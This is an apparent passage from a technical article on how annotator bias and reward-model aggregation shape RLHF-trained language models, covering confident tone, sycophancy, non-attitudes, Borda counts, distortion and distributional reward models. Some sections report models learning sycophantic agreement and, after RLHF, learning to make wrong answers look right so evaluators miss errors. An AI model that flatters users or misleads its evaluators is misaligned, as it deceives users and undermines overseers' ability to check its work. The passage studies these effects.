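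The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. They checked only about 60 answers per style, so their error rates have margins of around ten percentage points, and the data don't establish that assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones. But sample size can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%, which is much too large.

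Preference labels can reward the same confident tone. Other annotators' scores for the answers' overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness. Better answers may sound more confident, so the correlation alone does not prove that tone raised the scores. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did.

### Why more annotators do not help

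In that earlier experiment, the researchers used the most common of four annotators' verdicts on each answer. The tone experiment used a similar procedure, so the crowd rates in the table probably already reflect a vote.

Combining labels cancels independent mistakes but not a shared bias. Suppose annotators score the accuracy of an answer from 0 to 100. A confident tone raises everyone's score by b points, and each person also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of s. The expected squared error of the average of n annotators is:

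b² + s²/n

If b is 10 and s is 20, the typical error (the square root of this sum) is about 22 points for one annotator, 14 for four and 10.2 for a hundred. It never falls below 10, because extra annotators shrink only the second term.

### Agreeable answers to mistaken users

Annotators may also favour answers that agree with the user. A model's tendency to give such answers is known as sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict from these comparisons which answer the annotator had preferred.

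Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether annotators preferred it, although they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. These data can't show whether the annotators were making mistakes, since the user's beliefs may have been correct.

A second experiment used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that you should wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person. For each one, one answer convincingly agreed with the user, and another corrected the user and explained why. Five crowd workers compared each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

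The crowd workers were not the users who held these beliefs, so they had no personal stake in being told they were right. Those who chose the agreeable answer probably found its false argument convincing or liked how it was written. The researchers made the test demanding by generating 4,096 agreeable answers to each misconception and using a reward model to pick the best.

Difficulty depended on the probability that the model Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true. The hardest group includes "the Weight Watchers program is sensible and long-standing", which is partly a matter of opinion. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept and warn that some of the supposed misconceptions may be true. Some of the apparent mistakes at the hardest level may therefore be reasonable judgements.

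*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisits the question using Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and takes into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied by dataset. The effect was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The 2023 finding that preference data favours agreement still holds, but it is now weaker evidence that annotators reward flattery.

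The same paper cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which people preferred and trusted sycophantic advice about their own relationships. Flattery may matter more with such advice than in the misconception experiment, because the person judging the answer is also the one being flattered.

### Evaluators misled after training

If annotators overlook some errors more than others, training can teach a model to make the errors they overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests this on QuALITY, a question-answering benchmark, and APPS, a programming benchmark. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct, and the researchers compared their judgments with the known answers.

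After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct, or the false positive rate, rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. The training reward for the question-answering task was based on Chatbot Arena data.

Nobody had trained the models to deceive. A wrong answer earns a high reward if the evaluator misses the error, so training favours wrong answers that look right. Evaluators miss some kinds of error more often than others, so a model can gain reward by replacing errors they usually catch with errors they often miss.

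The time limit matters, because someone with an afternoon to test a program would probably catch more errors than someone with ten minutes. The error rates describe models from 2023 and 2024, so they should not be applied to current systems. But the underlying problem remains wherever a reward depends on approval from people who cannot fully check the answer.

### Answers without an opinion

Annotators sometimes give a label without holding a view, which is different from making a mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply survey research on "non-attitudes" to RLHF. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to be answering without a stable opinion.

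The researchers place annotators' responses on a range from no preference to a genuine one and suggest how to handle each type:

| Type of response | What produced it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers to complete the task | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
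| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the task or scale, for example | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though it may not be fully settled | Train on it and represent differences between people |

Researchers have proposed checking whether annotators give the same response when an item is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its two answers in the opposite order. A fourth check compares responses to different items that involve the same value. They applied some of these checks to PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100.

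The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified the first case as a non-attitude and the second as a constructed preference, because the neutral answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

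The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These classifications depend on their judgement. They decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, which helps explain why they classified every case involving a greeting or similar small talk as a non-attitude.

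The 44 cases also do not show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. More broadly, they found that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) received scores at least 15 points apart, but only 65 of the 136 had identical answers. In the rest, the person may have given different scores because the answers were different.

### Rewording the same request

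PluriHarms contained three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent despite their different wording.

| Subject of the request | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average harm rating, version A | Average harm rating, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
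| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Large individual differences were about equally common for the app and the reactor. For the app, increases and decreases almost cancelled out, so more annotators would give a more reliable average. For the reactor, the new wording lowered the average by about 15 points, and asking more people would not remove that shift.

One researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The first reactor request mentions "ignoring alarms". The second is about how to "maximize reactor power output" and suppress automatic shutdowns, but some annotators may have reasonably read it as less malicious.

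### Filtering inconsistent annotators

To see how inconsistency affects combined labels, the researchers calculated an inconsistency ratio for PluriHarms annotators:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within a harm theme / expected variance of the same number of their ratings chosen at random

Three language models sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept a label only when all three models assigned it. They calculated a ratio only where an annotator had rated at least five requests in a theme. A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rated requests within the theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means the ratings varied as much within the theme as in a random selection.

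The researchers then divided annotators at the median ratio. They repeatedly drew five people from the whole pool, five from the more consistent half and five from the less consistent half. Each group of five decided by majority vote whether each request was harmful, using 50 as the cutoff.

They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority label for 18.6% of requests and changed mean ratings by more than 13 points. The detailed results do not fully support this summary, because the 13.19-point difference is how much higher the more consistent half of annotators rated harm than the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by about 6.6 points.

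The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the counts in the appendix. Keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators reversed 17 labels, and keeping only the less consistent half reversed 11. The analysis covered about 91 requests if the 18.6% refers to the 17 reversals alone, or about 150 if it refers to all 28. In the second case, keeping the more consistent half changed only about 11% of the labels. The researchers also do not report what happened when they kept a random half, which would show how many close votes change simply because different people are voting.

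### Whether filtering removes errors or opinions

A filter could change the values in a dataset by removing one demographic group more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether characteristics such as race, sex, age, education, income and politics predicted 97 annotators' inconsistency ratios. These characteristics explained little or none of the variation. But the researchers could not rule out small effects, and they do not report the demographic makeup of the half they kept.

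Filtering out annotators with high inconsistency ratios mostly removes those who consider fewer requests harmful, because the ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with an annotator's average harm rating. The researchers argue that unstable judgements push the combined labels towards permissiveness. But permissive annotators may also have a considered view that is wrongly filtered out as inconsistency.

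The ratio can penalise annotators for distinguishing between requests. For example, five requests about self-harm might range from how to support a friend to how to cause an injury. An annotator who rates them all 95 because of the topic has zero variance and looks perfectly consistent. Another who rates them 5, 10, 40, 90 and 100 based on the specific request looks much less consistent, but may have judged them more carefully.

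Giving the same person the same request again avoids this problem, because both annotators would pass if they repeated their ratings. The researchers recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between, and using 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. If someone matches their earlier label on 80% of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. That could be enough to identify someone who answers almost at random, but not to rank ordinary annotators reliably.

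The researchers acknowledge that a valid label requires consistency, but that a consistent annotator can still be wrong. They do not check whether the consistent annotators were more accurate than the others. They also do not test whether filtering improves a reward model, which they leave as an open question.

### What an expert label can correct

Three invented examples show how the same vote can call for different responses. In each, six of ten annotators choose answer A, four choose answer B, and an expert chooses B.

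In the first case, a user's brother has been missing since the morning, and a friend has told the user to wait 24 hours before contacting the police. Answer A confidently agrees with the friend, while answer B advises reporting him missing now. A police officer chooses B because the waiting period is a myth. The officer's label corrects six mistakes, and the developer should use it even if a larger crowd still prefers A.

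In the second, a user asks what to feed a dog with kidney disease. Both answers give the same correct advice, but B begins with two sentences of sympathy. A vet prefers B. The vet can confirm that the advice is correct but has no special knowledge of whether this user wants sympathy, so the vet's preference is one more opinion about tone. If the annotators judge the pair again and several switch answers, they may have no firm preference, and a tie would describe their views better than a forced choice.

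In the third, a user's elderly mother has fallen twice but refuses to move into a care home. She is mentally capable of deciding for herself. Answer A suggests respecting her choice and making her home safer, while B suggests pressing her to move. Six of the ten annotators choose A. A geriatrician chooses B and explains that the risk of another serious fall is high. Two of the six had underestimated the risk and switch to B. The other four accept this estimate but still think the mother should decide. Replacing all ten labels with the geriatrician's would correct the two mistakes, but it would also remove the considered views of these four annotators from the data.

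## How a reward model turns divided labels into one value

When six annotators prefer one answer and four prefer another, the reward model still gives each answer a single score, which depends on who is in the annotator pool. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers, which can make it almost always favor the answer that only a narrow majority of annotators preferred.

### What the score gap records

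Suppose experts prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.8, while crowd annotators prefer A with probability 0.4. If experts supply a share w of the labels, the share of all labels that favour A is

p = 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.4w

Let d be A's score minus B's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is σ(d). Training looks for the d that minimises the average error on the labels:

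loss = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) equals p. Solving for d gives the log-odds of the pooled share:

d = ln[p / (1 − p)]

With no experts, p is 0.4 and the gap is −0.41, so B scores higher. The gap rises to zero when experts supply a quarter of the labels, to +0.41 when they supply half, and to +1.39 when they supply all of them.

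Training pools the labels before converting them to log-odds, so the pooled gap differs from the average of the two groups' gaps. For an even mix, the pooled gap is 0.41, while the average would be 0.49.

A gap of 0.41, like an agreement rate, does not show why annotators were split. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied or a lapse of attention.

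Majority voting before training widens the reward gap between two responses. If 60% of annotators prefer one response, a majority vote of three picks it about 65% of the time, which raises the gap from 0.41 to 0.61.

### How optimization amplifies a narrow majority

The developer next trains the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty for leaving the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove a known result about where this training ends. They rewrite the objective as a constant minus the divergence between the model and one particular distribution. A divergence can't fall below zero, so the best possible model matches that distribution exactly:

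new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

For two answers, the odds of A become

odds of A = starting odds × exp(d / β) = starting odds × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

If the starting model finds A and B equally likely, the starting odds are 1, and the new odds are the pooled odds raised to the power 1/β. The table shows the result for two penalties that Xiao and colleagues used in their experiments.

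| Labels from experts | Labels favouring A | Score gap | Model gives A, β = 1 | Model gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 2% |
| 20% | 48% | −0.08 | 48% | 31% |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 52% | +0.08 | 52% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | +0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| All | 80% | +1.39 | 80% | Over 99.9% |

With β = 1, the model reproduces the split in the labels. With β = 0.1, it raises the odds to the tenth power, so a 60 to 40 split becomes 98 to 2.

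The effect of adding experts depends on how many are already in the pool. Raising their share from 20% to 30% shifts the labels by only four percentage points but the model's behaviour from 31% to 69%. Raising it from half to all shifts the labels by 20 points and hardly changes the model's behaviour. So a developer who hires more experts and sees no change in behaviour can't conclude that experts and the crowd agree.

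Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse". They calculate that with β = 0.1, any preference above 70% in the reward model becomes more than 99% in the language model, even if the reward model represents the annotators perfectly.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The optimal model then gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(score), so in the two-answer example it gives A 60% of the time. Applied directly, the method sometimes produced gibberish, such as one word repeated many times, so they restricted the bonus to answers that have a reasonably high probability under the starting model. With β = 1, this version reduced their measure of the mismatch between Llama-2-7B and its reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

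Whether a model should match the split depends on why annotators disagree. In the earlier example of the missing brother, six of ten annotators accepted the 24-hour myth. A model that matched the split would give the wrong advice to 60% of users, and ordinary training with β = 0.1 would raise that to 98%. A 60 to 40 mix is easier to defend on a question of taste, such as how much sympathy to include in an answer about a sick dog, although many users would still get the version they like less.

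### What changes when the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes two equally likely answers, training that reaches its optimum, scores on their original scale, and no influence from other prompts, none of which holds exactly in practice.

The starting model often strongly favours one answer. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, and found that these starting models usually put nearly all the probability on one answer, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. Length may explain this, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its word fragments and shrinks as the text grows. If the starting odds are 99 to 1 against A, a pool that is half experts raises A to only 37% when β is 0.1, and to 1.5% when β is 1. The result is lower at the higher β because a stronger penalty preserves more of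 the starting model's bias and amplifies the annotators' majority less.

Comparing two exact texts may overstate that bias. "Answer A" could instead mean every wording of the same advice. If every wording earns the same score, the formula applies to their combined probability. The combined probabilities of two answers are probably less uneven than the probabilities of two exact texts.

Developers can also stop training before the model reaches the optimum. In the example with half experts, the model would then give A between 50% and 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues note that early stopping reduces the distortion but cannot remove it, because training still moves the model towards the same target.

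β alone does not determine how much a developer amplifies a majority, because the optimum depends only on the ratio of the scores to β. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Reward models can exaggerate score gaps when each pair has only one label. The observed share preferring a response is then 0% or 100%, and a flexible network can keep reducing its loss by pushing the two scores further apart. If training inflated the gap from 0.41 to 0.81, the aligned model would give A 99.97% of the time at β = 0.1. A larger β can correct for this, which is why Xiao and colleagues describe it as a possible calibration tool.

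The last assumption, that other prompts have no influence, is the least realistic. When each pair has only one label, the network can learn that 60% of annotators would prefer A only from the labels on similar pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that ordinary training also has to infer the strength of a preference from other comparisons, because a label records only which answer won.

This can strengthen or weaken the experts' influence. If experts label only medical prompts, the network may learn to give accuracy more weight on those prompts, and w would in effect be high for medicine and low elsewhere. But if the crowd favors long, confident answers in its labels on every other subject, the network may apply that preference to medicine too. We can't tell from the formula which effect will be larger.

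### Several answers and the Borda count

A reward model can match the annotators' split exactly when there are only two answers, but with three or more, one score per answer may not fit all the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores then rank the answers by Borda count, a term from voting that here means an answer's average chance of being preferred to the other answers.

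The reason lies in the condition that holds when the loss is at its minimum. If annotators compare every pair equally often, each answer must satisfy

sum of its predicted chances of winning = sum of its observed shares of wins

An answer's predicted chance of winning rises with its score, so the answer with more wins overall must have the higher score. The proof assumes that the reward model can assign any score to any answer.

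Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most customers come from higher-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A poorer student may need that information to afford college. The table adds three possible answers to this example, with invented benefits from 0 to 100, and assumes that students always choose the answer that benefits them most.

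| Answer | Benefit to higher-income students (80%) | Benefit to lower-income students (20%) | Average benefit | Borda count | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 60 | 20 | 52 | 90% | 2.60 |
| List of deadlines | 55 | 10 | 46 | 40% | 0.70 |
| Pell Grant | 50 | 100 | 60 | 20% | 0 |

The Pell Grant answer has the highest average benefit but the lowest score, because it loses to each of the other answers 80% of the time. The labels record only which answer was preferred, so they omit that the majority loses 5 or 10 points while the minority gains at least 80. The fitted scores, 2.60 for essay advice and 0 for the grant, also imply that 93% of students would choose essay advice over the grant, when the true figure is 80%. After training with β = 0.1 from equal starting probabilities, the chatbot would almost never mention the grant.

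More labels would not solve the problem. Suppose the grant information were worth only 25 points to the poorer students instead of 100. They would still choose it over the other answers, so every label would stay the same, but its average benefit would drop from 60 to 45, the lowest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify which answer has the highest average benefit.

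The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit under some conditions. One proven case is when individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. That might describe small differences in taste, but it does not describe the Pell Grant example, where the disagreement is concentrated on one answer.

Giving less weight to intense preferences isn't always a defect. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous. They also point out that a Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport. Someone who wants essay advice to win could vote against its closest rival in every comparison, even when they prefer the rival to the other option.

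### How far the outcome can fall short of average welfare

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how large this loss can become. They assume each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer and chooses between answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on those benefits. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any model could achieve to the average benefit the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means users could end up with half the average benefit that was possible.

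Suppose a person would choose a useless answer over an ideal one 1% of the time. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34 when there are many possible answers. The general bound is

distortion ≥ (k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

where k measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. It is about 4.6 in this example and has nothing to do with the penalty β.

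A worked case shows where the bound comes from. About 19% of users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other. The remaining 81% get nothing from A and 0.1 from every other answer. Someone in the minority chooses A 99% of the time. Someone in the majority sees little difference and chooses A about 39% of the time. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons:

0.187 × 0.99 + 0.813 × 0.387 ≈ 0.50

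All the other comparisons also split evenly, so the data do not distinguish A from the others. Yet A's average benefit is 0.187, which is 2.3 times the others' 0.081. The minority's benefit is ten times the majority's, but a probability cannot exceed 100%, so the labels understate the difference.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that without a limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this minimum, about 5.5 in the same example. With such a limit, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with k. Their analysis also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum in their setting.

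A reward model can score a worse answer higher when annotators mostly compare answers that the model will rarely give. Suppose 96% of users get a benefit of 1 from answer C, 0.22 from A and nothing from B, while 4% benefit only from B. If A and B were compared directly, 70% of choices would favour A. But if nearly all comparisons are against C, B wins 4.9% of its comparisons and A wins 4.6%, because the 4% reliably choose B over C, so B gets the higher score. If the starting model almost never writes C and training can't move it far, training pushes it towards B, whose average benefit is about a fifth of A's.

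This construction depends on a large mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and those that the model writes. Gölz and colleagues do not know how bad RLHF can be when the two match. That case is closer to a pipeline where annotators compare answers written by the starting model. Their figures are worst cases and do not estimate the loss in any existing chatbot.

They recommend a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, which achieves the 2.34 guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than giving each answer a single score.

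A developer who knows something about each user can do better by giving different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two equally large groups, each of which benefits only from its own answer. Any model that treats all users alike delivers an average benefit of one half, while a model given each user's group can deliver 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with the paper's method and 1.28 with Nash learning. The advantage depends on members of a group wanting similar things, and if group membership reveals nothing about preferences, the worst case is no better than before.

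All this work on welfare assumes that a person's choice is evidence of what benefits that person. This assumption suits disagreements about taste and some about values, but it suits errors poorly, because an annotator who believes the 24-hour myth gains nothing from hearing it repeated. It also doesn't account for the fact that annotators usually judge answers on behalf of users they will never meet.

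### How decisive reward models are on divided pairs

If a reward model fitted every pair separately, it would give two answers equal scores whenever annotators split evenly. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens in practice, using the individual labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

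One type of reward model predicted HelpSteer2's scores on a scale of 1 to 5. The figures below are for a version that was trained on combined scores instead of individual ones.

| How annotators judged the pair | Average gap between the two predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 1.57 |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Diverged, all cases | 1.22 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |

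The gap on all diverging pairs was 78% of the gap on agreed pairs. It was larger on the diverging pairs where annotators held significant preferences in opposite directions, which are the hardest cases in which to justify a single winner.

Some of this gap is reasonable. A pair can count as diverging when three of four annotators prefer the same answer, and a 75% share corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.10. The measure also doesn't record which answer scored higher, so random errors in either direction raise the average instead of cancelling out. Neither point explains why the most sharply divided pairs had larger gaps than diverging pairs in general.

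Zhang and colleagues found that reward models treated diverging pairs much like agreed ones even when trained on every individual label, rather than on combined labels, which hide the minority before training starts. Training on individual labels did make the models less decisive overall. On MultiPref, the average predicted chance that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring answer fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs, and from 66% to 58% on ties.

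The mixed-pool formula explains the overall drop, because majority labels exaggerate the larger side. It does not explain the failure to separate divided pairs from agreed ones. The assumption about other prompts probably does not hold here. The reward model was not trained on labels for the test pairs, so it had to score them using features learned from other pairs, such as length or layout. If most annotators like detailed answers, a detailed answer will score well even on a request that divides them.

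Reward models trained on every label are less confident, but a language model optimized against them would still heavily favor one answer. If the reward model predicts a 67% chance that one answer is preferred, a language model that starts out equally likely to give either answer and is trained with β = 0.1 would give the preferred one 99.9% of the time. At 58%, the average prediction for ties, it would still do so about 96% of the time.

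### Rewards as distributions

A reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this approach, called distributional preference learning. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns a probability to each of several possible scores. A wide distribution means people would probably rate the answer differently. The width represents disagreement that would remain even with unlimited data, not uncertainty from having too few labels.

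"Distributional Preference Learning" tests its method on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model received no information about which instruction applied to each label. In the version that predicts a mean and variance for each answer's score, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. This fell to 53% for the combined data, which showed that the labels followed conflicting criteria.

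The earlier version of the method learned only from which answer won. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to learn also from ties and from whether a preference was slight or significant. A difference below 0.5 between two sampled scores counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training fits the predicted share of each label to the share of annotators who gave it. A second model, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts how many annotators will give an answer each score from 1 to 5.

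The researchers compared detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more likely to be divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
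| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original version | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' version | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores from 1 to 5 | Not applicable | 0.648 |

For the ordinary Bradley-Terry models, the researchers treated a small score gap as a sign of a divided pair, which worked slightly worse than guessing. The best distributional model on each dataset scored about 0.16 higher than the ordinary models at detecting divided pairs. On MultiPref, the new mean-and-variance model predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary model, at about 66%, so better detection did not reduce accuracy there.

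Detection of divided pairs is still weak. Suppose 15% of pairs are sharply divided, as in HelpSteer2, and the detector's ratings follow bell curves of equal width for divided and other pairs. With an AUROC of 0.648, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs would catch only about 23% of the divided ones, and fewer than a third of the flagged pairs would be divided. A developer could use such a detector to choose pairs for extra labels, but deleting or relabeling pairs based on its ratings alone would be risky.

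Kaufmann and colleagues' method ranks comparisons by a sign of preference strength, such as agreement among annotators, and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to stronger preferences. This would reduce the gap on divided pairs. But the method treats an even split as a weak preference, even though the split may come from two groups with strong and opposite views.

### Choosing an answer after detecting a division

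Even with a perfect detector of disagreement, a developer would not know which answer the model should give. Annotators split six to four on the missing brother, the sick dog and the elderly mother, but the three cases called for different responses. A wide distribution of scores does not show which kind of case produced it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution, which penalises answers that some people would rate very badly. They tested this rule on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. With the bottom-1% rule, the best distributional model did so for 13.4% and judged helpfulness with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

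The distributional model achieved this only with the rule. Without it, the model's average scores ranked the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model's scores did. The rule worked because the harmful answers were the ones that one side scored low, and the researchers wanted that side to prevail. On a political or religious question, the same rule could favour an evasive answer that nobody strongly dislikes over a direct one that most people want.

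Zhang and colleagues mention other policies, such as refusing whenever some users think the model should refuse, or asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request. Each policy is a value judgement, and automated evaluation may penalise models that follow it. They used their detector to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which a language model judges chatbots' answers. On 21 of these prompts, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. On six others, a chatbot asked the user to clarify, and that answer lost in five of the six cases.

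## Training experiments that change who gives the feedback

The Bradley-Terry calculations predict that a model will behave differently if different people supply the labels. Researchers can test this by changing the annotators while keeping the starting model and training method the same. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with groups that differed in gender, politics and ethnicity.

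### Ratings from the United States and Germany

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five prompts, each with a chatbot's answer, and rated the answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. The study used 1,761 answers, each rated by about three people.

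All the prompts were about gender. One user asked why Australian women are aggressive and stupid. Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a model with no safety filter, wrote every answer. The researchers told it to write some answers as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so raters saw a wide range of views.

People who rated the same answer chose different points on the scale about 85% of the time. When raters judged an answer emotionally aware, they also judged it toxic 21% of the time and stereotypically biased 34% of the time. In one case, the model responds to an insult about women by praising them as caring and nurturing, which a rater could find both kind and stereotyped.

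Ali and colleagues then estimated how each characteristic affected the ratings while holding the others constant. The table shows the differences they later tested in trained models. The odds ratio is the second group's odds of giving a higher rating divided by the first group's. The next column converts this ratio into percentages, assuming that 40% of the first group agreed that an answer had the quality.

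| Quality | First and second group | Odds ratio | Second group's agreement if the first group's is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Women, men | 0.82 | 35% |
| Emotional awareness | Liberals, conservatives | 1.27 | 46% |
| Emotional awareness | White, Black | 1.44 | 49% |

The abstract says that conservatives rated answers 27.9% higher on emotational awareness than liberals did. In the regression tables, 27.9% is the figure for sensitivity, and emotional awareness is 27.1%. Both are changes in odds. In the example above, a 27.1% increase in odds raises agreement by only six percentage points.

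Seven of the 70 comparisons in the tables have p-values of 0.01 or less, when chance alone would produce about one. Most of the seven differences are therefore probably real. The conservatives' difference on emotional awareness has the weakest support, with a p-value of 0.01. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

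The researchers turned the ratings into preference pairs, with the better-rated answer preferred. They used DPO to train a separate version of a model on each group's ratings, with equal amounts of data for the two versions in each comparison. They repeated this with seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rated the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not.

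| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 (p = 0.010) |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 (p = 0.001) |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 (p = 0.002) |

These differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points are averages over the seven models. They are small in absolute terms, but the two for emotional awareness are more than half as large as the gain from training itself. Ali and colleagues found that training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by only 0.083 over the untrained models. The difference between women's and men's ratings is smaller relative to the effect of training, because training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.24.

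Conservative and Black raters found the original answers more emotionally aware than liberal and White raters did, yet the models trained on conservative and Black raters' scores were rated lower for emotional awareness. The two results are compatible. Each person rated only five of the 1,761 answers, so most preference pairs probably compare scores from different people. A cold answer scored by a generous rater can then rank above a warm answer scored by a strict one, which weakens the training. The lower scores could also mean that the groups have different ideas of emotional awareness.

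The researchers found no significant differences between models trained on different groups' ratings when they compared them on the quality the models had not been trained for. For instance, the model trained on women's toxicity ratings was about as emotionally aware as the one trained on men's. Training for one quality did change the other, though. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings also lowered toxicity by about 0.15, and training on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training for it directly. Either the groups' ratings shifted the untrained quality by similar amounts, or the shifts varied too much from model to model for the test to detect a difference.

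### Whether the groups caused the differences

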